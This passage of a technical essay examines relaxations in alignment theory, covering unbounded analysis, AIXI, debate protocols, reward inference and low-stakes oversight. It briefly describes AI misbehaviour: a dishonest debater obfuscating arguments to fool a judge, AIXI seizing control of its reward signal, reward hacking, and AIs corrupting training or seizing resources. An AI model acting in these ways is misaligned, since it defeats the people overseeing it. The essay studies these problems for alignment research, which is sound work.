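- *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses changes to activations to make a model less sensitive to how users word a question.
- *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains on statements from a personality questionnaire while the adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable ones. The paper argues that activations represent concepts more abstractly than words do, so training at that level can have more lasting effects.
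- *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better balance between robustness and cost, without having to retrain all of a model's parameters.

Such gains can make a model safer in practice, but the evidence for them has to come from attacks that somebody has tried. To certify a model using latent training, a researcher would need a proven limit on how far any real attack can move the activations, and a verifier that can check every change within that limit. For images, the limit on pixel changes provides the limit on activations, and the triangles help with the checking. For text, researchers would first have to define which prompts count as attacks.

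## Dropping the limit on compute

Large neural networks are hard to verify mainly because the exact answer takes too long to compute. In much of alignment theory, researchers set such limits aside and ask what would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited. Yudkowsky calls this *unbounded analysis*. He defends it by arguing that if we can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, we can't solve it with less.

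### From Poe to Deep Blue

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and concluded correctly that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculation follows from the one before, but a position on the board doesn't determine the next move.

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly. It lists every legal continuation to the end of the game, marks each ending as a win, loss or draw, and works backward, assuming both sides choose their best moves. The list is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. But Shannon estimated that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games, and a computer that examined a million per second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years.

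Shannon therefore also sketched a practical program, which looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years later, in 1997. One of the ideas developed in between was alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move once the search shows it is no better than one already examined, much as branch and bound drops a case. Pruning keeps the answer exact, but at best it reduces the number of games to search to roughly its square root, which is still 10⁶⁰. Deep Blue had to stop its search early and estimate, so its play only approximated perfect play, with no proof of how close it came.

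In Yudkowsky's reading, Poe didn't understand what work a chess player has to do, while Shannon's successors understood it but lacked a fast way to do it. He placed alignment at Poe's stage, because nobody could write a program that would be a safe and beneficial AI even on an unlimited computer. Asking for such a program exposes confusion early and gives people something definite to argue about. AIXI, for example, has an exact definition, so when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that AIXI was meant to work differently.

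He concedes several weaknesses. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would catch may survive. Unbounded models also tend to include other simplifications, such as an agent that knows its surroundings perfectly or sits safely outside them. Conclusions that depend on these simplifications may not hold for real systems. A researcher can also assume away the thing that was confusing, as happens when the model lets an agent simulate its successor exactly.

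### Which conclusions carry over

Yudkowsky's inference is the same one optimizers make when they conclude that a problem has no solution because its relaxation has none. A proof that no program works on an unlimited computer would also show that no program works on a real one.

Showing that a problem is impossible even with unlimited compute takes a proof. Poe claimed that machine chess was impossible in principle, and he was wrong. The extra computing power must also go only to the designer. In Moser and colleagues' impossibility proof for automatic gates, the updates have unlimited time too, so the result doesn't rule out a gate for updates with a time limit.

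The opposite inference is invalid, because a problem that can be solved on an unlimited computer may not be solvable on a real one. Shannon's perfect chess program is correct, but it needs too much computation ever to be run.

### The cost of reaching agreement

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) looked for limits on alignment that no amount of computing power can remove. The final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some of them people and some AIs, about M objectives, such as harmlessness or privacy. Each objective gives each of D possible states of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, exchange messages, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree once any two agents' expected scores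 on every objective differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

These agents are honest and perfectly rational, and no message gets lost. Nayebi argues that if agreement takes a lot of resources even under these conditions, it can only take more in practice. The table gives the minimum resources needed in the worst case, up to a constant factor. In it, ν is the distance between the agents' initial beliefs, and T is the time the agents need to draw one round of samples.

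| Minimum cost | Does it hold with unlimited computing power? |
|---|---|
| M N² log(1/ε) bits | Yes, for every way of communicating |
| M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits | Yes, if the agents' final beliefs end up close together |
| M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | Yes, if each message shifts beliefs by a limited factor and the agents first build a shared prior in a prescribed way |
| M T eᴰ units of time | No, only for agents that learn one another's beliefs by sampling |

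The first three bounds are measured in bits, so faster thinking doesn't reduce them. For ten agents, 100 objectives and a tolerance of 1%, the first gives about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, times the unknown constant. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The number of bits becomes a serious problem only if there are a great many objectives, such as one for each of a billion situations. Nayebi concludes that developers should settle on a short list of values. That follows if the agents learn nothing about the next objective from agreeing on one, but human values may overlap enough that they would.

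The model also leaves out deference, which real agents are capable of. A person could announce a score for each objective and nine obedient AIs could adopt it, which would take far fewer messages than a discussion between every pair. A rational agent with its own evidence wouldn't just adopt the announced score. Idealizing the agents therefore removes some options as well as obstacles, and the bound may not apply to an AI that defers to people.

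The second bound is at most double the first when ε is 1/2 or less, because ν is at most 1. The third is much larger when there are many states. With a billion states and ν at 0.1, the term Dν is 100 million. From this Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, where an AI earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is unavoidable in large state spaces even for agents with unlimited compute. But such an agent could communicate in some way that the third bound doesn't cover. Nayebi's method for reaching agreement takes on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, which grows with D. The general bound leaves open whether this is true of every method.

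An analysis that assumes unlimited compute would not reveal the fourth obstacle. Suppose two agents' beliefs differ only about a rare state with a probability of about e⁻ᴰ. If D is 50, that state occurs about once in 5 × 10²¹ samples. Agents with unlimited compute could instead compare their beliefs directly. Beliefs this similar already give almost the same expected scores, so the agents need that many samples only to find the rare state, which matters if that state is a disaster.

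Nayebi also calculates how many steps one method would take if limited agents had to pass for perfectly rational ones. With two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for that method, so it doesn't show that limited agents need nearly that many steps.

### AIXI with a time limit

AIXI is to general intelligence roughly what Shannon's perfect program is to chess. For each action it could take, AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations, and adds up

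2^(−length of the program in bits) × the reward that would follow under that program.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and AIXI has one action left. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so the weights are 80% and 20%. One action gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, for an expected reward of 0.8. Another gives 0 and 3, for an expected reward of 0.6, so AIXI takes the first.

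Even unlimited ordinary computing power would not be enough to run AIXI exactly, because some programs never produce their next output and no general method can tell which ones. Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps.

1. Before acting, it searches through all proofs up to a chosen length. It keeps each program that provably never overstates the reward it can expect.
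2. At each decision, it runs every remaining program, which proposes an action and gives an expected reward.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. By AIXI's own measure, it provably does at least as well as any program within those limits that can be proved never to overrate its own expected reward. Unlike AIXI, it finishes computing each decision, but this takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ. With l at 100, enough for about 12 letters of text, there are about 10³⁰ programs. At a microsecond each, one decision would take about three million times the age of the universe. By comparison with those 100 bits, a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up roughly 10¹¹ bits.

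The guarantee is also weaker than the one for threshold rounding, because it compares AIXItl only with other programs of its own size and puts no limit on how far AIXItl falls short of AIXI.

### Debate with unlimited debaters

Debate between AIs has gone through the full cycle of relaxation and repair. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to judge answers that are too complex for them to check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. If the debaters have unlimited compute and the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, the honest debater can win on any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

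Suppose Alice claims that a program will answer "yes" after 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion. The judge can't run that many steps, so Alice states what the computer's memory will contain halfway through, and Bob picks the half he says contains a mistake. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 40 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it. If Alice's first claim was false, at least one half always contains an error, so Bob can keep picking that half until only a wrong step is left. If everything she says is true, the last step will be correct whichever halves he picks.

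Debating a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would take only 1,000 rounds, but no real debater could work out what the memory contains halfway through. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls the original assumption that debaters have unlimited compute too strong.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Limiting debates to questions that the debaters can answer is not enough, because a dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

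Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x has factors without finding them, so Bob knows she is lying. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. To point to the false claim, Bob has to know roughly where a factor is, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked into ten again, and he has almost no chance of picking a range that contains a factor every time.

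With unlimited compute, Bob would factor x and win. The 2018 result therefore doesn't carry over to debaters with limited compute, even on a question both can answer quickly. In experiments, Barnes also saw obfuscated arguments arise without anyone planning them.

Debaters with unlimited computing power also don't give a pessimistic bound. Suppose two debaters each present a file as the original of a contract. The judge compares the files with a published fingerprint, a short code computed from the original. Nobody with limited computing power can forge a second file with the same fingerprint, but an unlimited debater can.

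| Dispute | Both debaters limited | Both debaters unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Is x prime? (settled by dividing the ranges) | The liar can win | The honest debater wins |
| Which file is the original? (settled by fingerprint) | The honest debater wins | The liar can win |

The result for unlimited debaters is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what limited debaters can do, because removing the limit gives both the designer's ally and the adversary more computing power. Debates of reasonable length between unlimited debaters can settle only questions in PSPACE, but even this isn't a firm upper bound for limited debaters. Cryptographers have protocols for checking claims that probably lie outside PSPACE, as long as cheaters can't forge cryptographic fingerprints.

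### Limiting only the honest debater

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras repaired the theory with *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater needs only a modest amount of computing power. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), the guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Because only the adversary is assumed to have unlimited power, the assumption gives a valid pessimistic bound.

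To achieve this, the debaters no longer repeatedly divide claims into smaller ones. Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. In the dispute about x, she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which she can't do.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge then has to read very little. Suppose the question depends on a circuit with about a million gates, each of which combines two inputs by a simple rule. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those bits, the output and the two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. Bob only has to run the circuit himself to find the error. The paper also proves that, for everything debate can decide efficiently, the judge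 needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, but that theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters.

When a step depends on a person's opinion, the answer may vary from one occasion to the next. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe the version of doubly-efficient debate for this case. At each step Alice states the probability of a "yes," and the debaters jointly produce a random number, which neither controls, to decide which answer goes into the record. Bob may stop the debate to dispute any probability, which the judge then tests on repeated samples. If errors in single judgments affect the result as weakly as the standard case allows (sensitivity constant K = 1), the formula gives about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, but a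 protocol can be efficient in theory and still need far more samples than people could provide.

Writing out the whole argument also takes a lot of work. A system that wrote a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

### Letting the doubter give probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate* (2025) brings back the repeated division but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to the size of his error. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins.

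Suppose Alice needs all ten of her subclaims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides another flaw among ten in the next round, he is off by about 0.01, so obfuscation barely helps her.

The same reply also works against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can still give each a 90% chance and again be off by only 0.1. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

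To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that honest arguments are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, the worst possible for ten. Suppose instead that a claim is true if most of nine studies support it, and six do. At least two of the six would have to be wrong at once to overturn the majority, which has probability at most 3ε, so ρ = 3. Conclusions that rest on a lot of independent evidence tend to be stable, unlike mathematical proofs in which every step is essential.

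Safety doesn't depend on the stability assumption. If an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average, but some correct arguments will lose. In operations research terms, the repair is a restriction, because it gives up some of the original class of problems to get a method that is usable on the rest.

The theorem compares Alice's rewards. With d rounds, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Bob can hold any Alice's average reward to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. For this he needs a number of calls to Alice's own abilities proportional to

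q × 2³q × n × d² ÷ η²,

where 2³q means 2 to the power 3q, q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question in bits.

This is comparable effort only as theorists use the term. With nine subclaims, five rounds and a 1,000-bit question, Alice's honest reward could be as low as 1/729. If η is a tenth of that, the formula gives about 10²¹ calls, although the full tree of subclaims has only 9⁵ = 59,049 ends to check. The method saves work only for much deeper arguments with few subclaims in each round. The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists by building it from the correct answers, which nobody has in advance. Developers would have to hope that training finds such a strategy.

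The main theorem behind the guarantee was wrong in the first version of the paper, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later became coauthors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim separately.

### A matching lower bound

Those three and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can either choose a subclaim to dispute further or object that Alice's argument depends too heavily on single subclaims. Alice loses if his objection is right.

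Bob uses a linear program to choose a subclaim. He gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is ρ. In the example with nine studies, errors in any two of the six supporting ones could overturn the majority, so the linear program is the vertex-cover relaxation on a complete graph with six vertices. Each of the six gets a weight of 1/2, for a total of 3. A whole-number solution would have to give five of them a weight of 1. Bob doesn't need to round, because he can pick a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights, which here makes all six equally likely. If Alice's claim is false, at least two of the six are false, so he finds a false one with probability at least 1/3.

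Over five rounds, his chance of following the lie to the end is at least 1 in 243. About 1,120 debates give him a 99% chance of catching it, compared with 59,049 separate checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor if it treats human judgment as a *black box*, asking questions without knowing how people arrive at their answers. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find the flaw. Because the limit is on the number of questions, faster calculation alone doesn't help.

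The new guarantee is also stronger. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the leader and Bob the follower. Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and it works only on average over many questions. In the new protocol, following the rules honestly is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

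Holland and colleagues point out that these guarantees cover the verdict but not what else the debaters convey to the judge. The guarantees also take the debaters' abilities as given. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the 2018 model assumed an AI able to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and argues that theories of oversight should start from how a system learns.

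## Dropping the limit on data

More computing power can't supply facts that nobody has observed, so alignment researchers sometimes assume unlimited data as well. They suppose, for example, that a designer has a complete record of how people behave, or knows what people want. Operations researchers have a precise version of this step called *information relaxation*, in which the analyst lets a decision-maker see the future but penalizes the use of that knowledge.

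### Charging for foresight

Suppose a shop can buy up to 10 units of a product for 1 each and sell them for 3 each. Demand will be either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and unsold units are worthless. Each unit ordered costs 1 and brings in 1.5 on average, so the best order is 10 units, for an expected profit of 5.

If the owner learned the demand before ordering, she would order 10 units when demand was 10 and none when it was 0. Her profit would be 20 or 0, an average of 10. This is a relaxation because she could still ignore what she knows and order 10 every time. So an average profit of 10 is an upper bound, but it is twice the real optimum.

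Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, tighten such bounds by penalizing decisions that use the extra information. For the shop, a suitable charge is the actual revenue minus the revenue the owner would expect from the same order without foresight:

charge = 3 × min(order, demand) − 1.5 × order.

An owner who always orders 10 pays 15 when demand is 10 and gets a credit of 15 when demand is 0. More generally, anyone who orders without foresight pays nothing on average, so the best result after the charge is still an upper bound. Profit minus the charge is 0.5 × order whatever the demand, so the bound falls to 5, which equals the optimum.

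| Plan | Average profit | Average charge | After the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always order 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Order 10 only when demand is 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

As with the budget, the analyst can still set the wrong charge for information. Halving this charge gives a bound of 6.25. Doubling it gives a bound of 10 again, because when demand is 0 the owner can order 10 useless units just to collect the credit.

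With many rounds of decisions, the ideal charge depends on how much an optimal plan would earn from each point onward. An analyst who knew that would already have the optimum, so analysts use an estimate. A poor estimate loosens the bound, but the bound remains valid as long as the charge averages zero for anyone without foresight.

In a tutorial with the same title, Brown and Smith (2022) apply this to a shop that orders stock over five periods to minimize its costs. They compare two patterns of demand with the same averages, one much more variable than the other. Their charge covers only the current period's costs.

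| | Steadier demand | More variable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal cost | 293.94 | 607.14 |
| Lower bound with free foresight | 248.00 | 248.00 |
| Lower bound with the charge | 292.58 | 599.85 |

If the shop knew demand in advance, it would order exactly what it would sell, an average of 124 units at 2 each. The bound is therefore the same for both patterns, although the extra uncertainty more than doubles the real cost.

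Revealing less information can also bring the bound closer to the optimal cost. In a version where market conditions change at random and demand is highly variable, free knowledge of everything gave a bound of 46.5% of the optimal cost, while free knowledge of only the market conditions, not the demand, gave 98.6%.

### Complete knowledge of behavior

In 2015 Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem." The designer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

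Predicting what people do isn't enough for an AI to outperform them. A perfect model of a chess player predicts both the player's good moves and the blunders, so an AI that copied it would play no better than the player. To do better, the AI has to identify which moves were mistakes. This is why Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair."

johnswentworth notes that the hard part of a data scientist's job is usually turning the real objective into a prediction problem and collecting the right data. Nobody knows how to do that here, because the table lists what the person did and has no column for what the person wanted.

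Only the designer gets the extra data, so the easy problem is a true relaxation of inferring goals from a limited record of behavior. A proof that the easy problem is impossible to solve would therefore apply to the limited-data problem too.

### The same behavior from opposite wishes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives such a proof for methods that rely on behavior and a preference for simple explanations. It splits each explanation of a person's behavior into a *reward function* R, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

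Suppose a person always chooses cake over fruit. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Score for cake | Score for fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the higher score | 1 | 0 |
| Choose the lower score | −1 | 0 |
| Choose cake whatever the scores | 0 | 0 |
| Want the higher score but give in to temptation | 0 | 1 |

In fact, behavior alone can't rule out any reward function, because a planner that ignores its input and outputs π will work with any of them.

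Many explanations often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Their proof has four steps.

1. Anyone with a pair that fits can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
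2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair. One option is a planner that ignores its input, with a reward of 0 for everything. Another is a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximizes it. A third reverses the signs of that reward and has the planner minimize it.
3. These three "degenerate" pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit, although none of them is a sensible account of the person.
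4. Now take the true pair, and replace R with −R and the planner with one that reverses the sign of its input before planning. The two minus signs cancel, so the behavior is the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

By step 4, simplicity gives little reason to reject the idea that people want the exact opposite of what they really want, though it might give some. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a reversed pair ten bits longer than the true pair would be about 1,000 times less likely. But if the true pair were thousands of bits longer than the degenerate pairs, the same rule would favor the degenerate pairs by a much larger factor.

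Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair takes much longer to describe than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate or wine. It also depends on judgments about what counts as irrational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. If the conjecture is false, the true pair is roughly as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity still doesn't single it out. A contrived programming language could make the true pair the shortest, but one would already need to know the true pair to choose that language.

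More data can't help, because the proof already gives the designer the whole policy. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short general argument. Suppose two possible worlds produce identical records but require different actions. A method that uses only the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its success rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2, however long the records are.

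The potential loss is large. Suppose an assistant must serve either cake or fruit, and gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. If it flips a coin, it averages 0, which is 1 below the best possible result, while always being wrong would put it 2 below. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible one.

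In the theorem, the designer can observe unlimited behavior but has no other evidence. Real designers observe less behavior, but they can also study brains, draw on their own experience of being human, and make assumptions. So the result rules out methods that use only behavior and simplicity, but other methods may work.

### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need "normative assumptions," assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that nobody could deduce from observation alone. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

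A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational* and choose each option with probability proportional to e^(β × reward). Someone who picks tea over coffee 73% of the time values tea 1 unit more than coffee if β is 1, but values coffee 1 unit more than tea if β is −1. The data can't determine the sign of β, so the designer assumes it is positive.

Inferring preferences from behavior works well when people mostly know what they are doing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system for Google Maps that inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Christiano expects such inference to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

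*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to a wrong reward function. When actions can vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. A complete record of behavior would also include what a person would do when drugged or deceived, and a model that assumes people are always rational would treat those actions as evidence of what the person wants too.

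A designer might instead look inside the decision-maker. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he is playing confidently. The two reward functions are opposites, but both explain the call. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But the designer would have to know that a variable named "probability of winning" actually represents that probability, and nobody has labeled the variables in a human brain.

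Schwarzer and colleagues propose training a network on examples of behavior whose goals are already known, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behavior. They prove that, with enough data, the network's inferences are as accurate as the evidence allows, even when the behavior is very clumsy. The proof assumes that the behavior the network sees in use comes from the same distribution as its training examples. Researchers can easily supply known goals for a robot arm that has to reach a target, but not for a mayor planning a city.

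Finally, a designer can intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed at different rates. Suppose two options succeed 40% and 60% of the time, and the user overlooks half of all successes. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 20% and 30% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which kind of user it is, no matter how many choices are recorded.

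Confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes, so an observer can test for it. The observer makes the user stick with a favorite option, causes it to fail many times in a row, and then lets the user choose freely. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a biased one explains the failures away and picks it again. Each forced failure causes a fixed loss, and the observer can calculate in advance how many failures the test needs.

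The proof applies only to users who are already very confident. If a biased user's chance of noticing a failure is the square of their remaining doubt, an error rate of 10% requires a user who began with no opinion and remembers about 59 successes and no failures. The test also can't detect users who overlook successes, because they see a forced failure just as unbiased users do.

### What each kind of data leaves open

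Data can leave preferences ambiguous even when people make no systematic mistakes. Suppose someone always turns left in a corridor, and the left door leads to a café. They may like the café, or they may like turning left. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of such rewards, which predict the same behavior "regardless of how rich the data is." Changing the environment can help distinguish between them. If the doors swap places, a rational person's next choice shows which explanation is right. Rawat and Rust report that two sufficiently different environments determine a rational agent's rewards up to a constant. Changing the environment can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair, because it predicts the same choices as the original pair in every environment.

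People may also still be finding out what they like, as when someone tries different genres of film. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves that what an observer can learn then depends on how the viewer learns. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, the observer can identify a favorite genre but not how much more the viewer values it than the others. If the viewer's choices settle into the noisily rational pattern, the observer can also calculate these differences from how often the viewer chooses each genre. With β at 1, for example, a viewer who ends up choosing thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30% of the time values thrillers about 0.69 more than comedies.

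Language model developers mostly collect comparisons between two replies, which don't show how much better one reply is than the other. Suppose one model is better at medical questions and another at poems. Two users may agree about every pair of replies but disagree about which model is better overall, because one cares more about medicine. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses a similar case to prove that no number of comparisons is enough to identify the best model. To identify it, developers would also have to ask how strong each preference is.

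Disagreement between people is ambiguous as well. If half of a group prefers each reply, they may have firm and opposite tastes, or they may all be indifferent and have had to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines what we can learn from such forced choices. Offering a "no preference" option is one way to get more information. If 84% of people prefer one reply, its average advantage could be 1 with a standard deviation of 1, or 10 with a standard deviation of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that separating the average from the spread requires more than comparisons, and that adding two reference labels is enough.

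The problem of opposite wishes returns when the judges' reliability is unknown. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that comparisons determine only the product of a judge's reliability and the difference in reward. If we reverse the sign of every reward and assume that every judge tends to pick the worse reply, we expect the same comparisons. A designer who knows that one of the judges is right more often than wrong can determine the sign of the rewards.

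More data also can't fix a model that is unable to represent the real preferences. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each reply a single score. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences in KL divergence.

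Researchers who study AI systems from the outside have a similar problem, because an AI's past behavior only partly reveals how it models the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore examines the range of actions the AI might take in new conditions.

### Perfect knowledge of values, free of charge

Alignment arguments that assume perfect knowledge of human values rarely include a penalty for using it. MIRI's diamond example replaces human values with a goal that people can state, and Turner assumed a known utility function while developing his measure of impact. Omitting the penalty doesn't invalidate an impossibility result, but it matters when someone uses the relaxed problem to conclude that a design would work or to choose between designs.

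Suppose an assistant can take one of two actions for a user. The right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, and each is equally likely to be right. The assistant can also do nothing, which is worth 0, or ask the user first, which subtracts 0.2 from the value. If the user answers correctly, the best plan is to ask and then act, which is worth 0.8.

| | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem | Ask, then act | 0.8 |
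| Free knowledge of the user's wishes | Act without asking | 1 |
| Knowledge with a charge | Ask, then act | 0.8 |

The charge is the same as in the shop example. When an assistant acts without asking, the charge is the actual value of its action minus the value it should have expected. That expected value is 0, so the charge cancels the action's entire value, and asking becomes worthwhile again. Without the charge, the bound is valid but the plan is bad, because an assistant that already knows the answer has no reason to ask.

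If the user's answers reveal nothing about their wishes, the best real plan is to do nothing, which has a value of 0. The bound calculated as if those wishes were known is still 1, just as the shop's bound was 248 for both patterns of demand.

To calculate such a charge for human values, a researcher would need a list of what people might want, a probability for each possibility, and a common scale for comparing them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result affects the probabilities, because the list would have to include both the true preferences and their exact opposite, and behavior alone could never change how likely one is relative to the other.

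Some researchers do account for the difficulty of obtaining information. Nayebi counts the bits that agents must exchange to agree, Biechy and colleagues penalize each forced failure, and Schwarzer and colleagues require examples with known goals. These requirements and penalties apply to acquiring knowledge, whereas the shop's charge cancels the advantage of being given it. None of the three uses them to correct an argument that began by assuming perfect knowledge of values.

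A researcher who can't calculate the charge could still reveal less, as Brown and Smith did when they revealed the market conditions but not the demand. For example, the researcher could assume the AI knows how people rank any two replies but not how strong their preferences are. Developers can collect rankings, so a design that works under this assumption depends less on information that nobody knows how to get.

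## Dropping the limit on oversight

Even a developer who knew exactly what people want would still have to tell whether an AI system is doing it. The overseer can approve a harmful action by mistake, or recognize the harm only when it is too late to undo. Alignment researchers sometimes assume one of these problems away. They suppose either that no single mistake does much damage, so the overseer can always correct the system later, or that the overseer is always right. Each assumption leaves a different task:

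| | The overseer is always right | The overseer makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one mistake is cheap** | Keep correcting the system | Find a good way to judge its actions |
| **One mistake can be a disaster** | Prevent rare failures in advance | The full problem |

### When mistakes are cheap

In 2021 Christiano proposed working on the top right-hand cell, which he called *low-stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behavior over a period far longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

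Christiano also gives a formal goal. Suppose the system makes T decisions, a bad decision loses at most ρ, and k decisions go by before the system can learn from any one of them. Its total loss, compared with an aligned system, should be at most a constant times

ρ × k × √T.

For example, suppose an assistant answers emails, a bad answer costs at most $1, and retraining lags 100 emails behind. If the constant is 1, the loss over a million emails is at most $100,000, or 10 cents per email. Over 100 million emails, it is at most $1 million, or 1 cent per email. But if one bad answer could cost $10 million, the limit over a million emails would be $1 trillion, which is too high to offer any protection.

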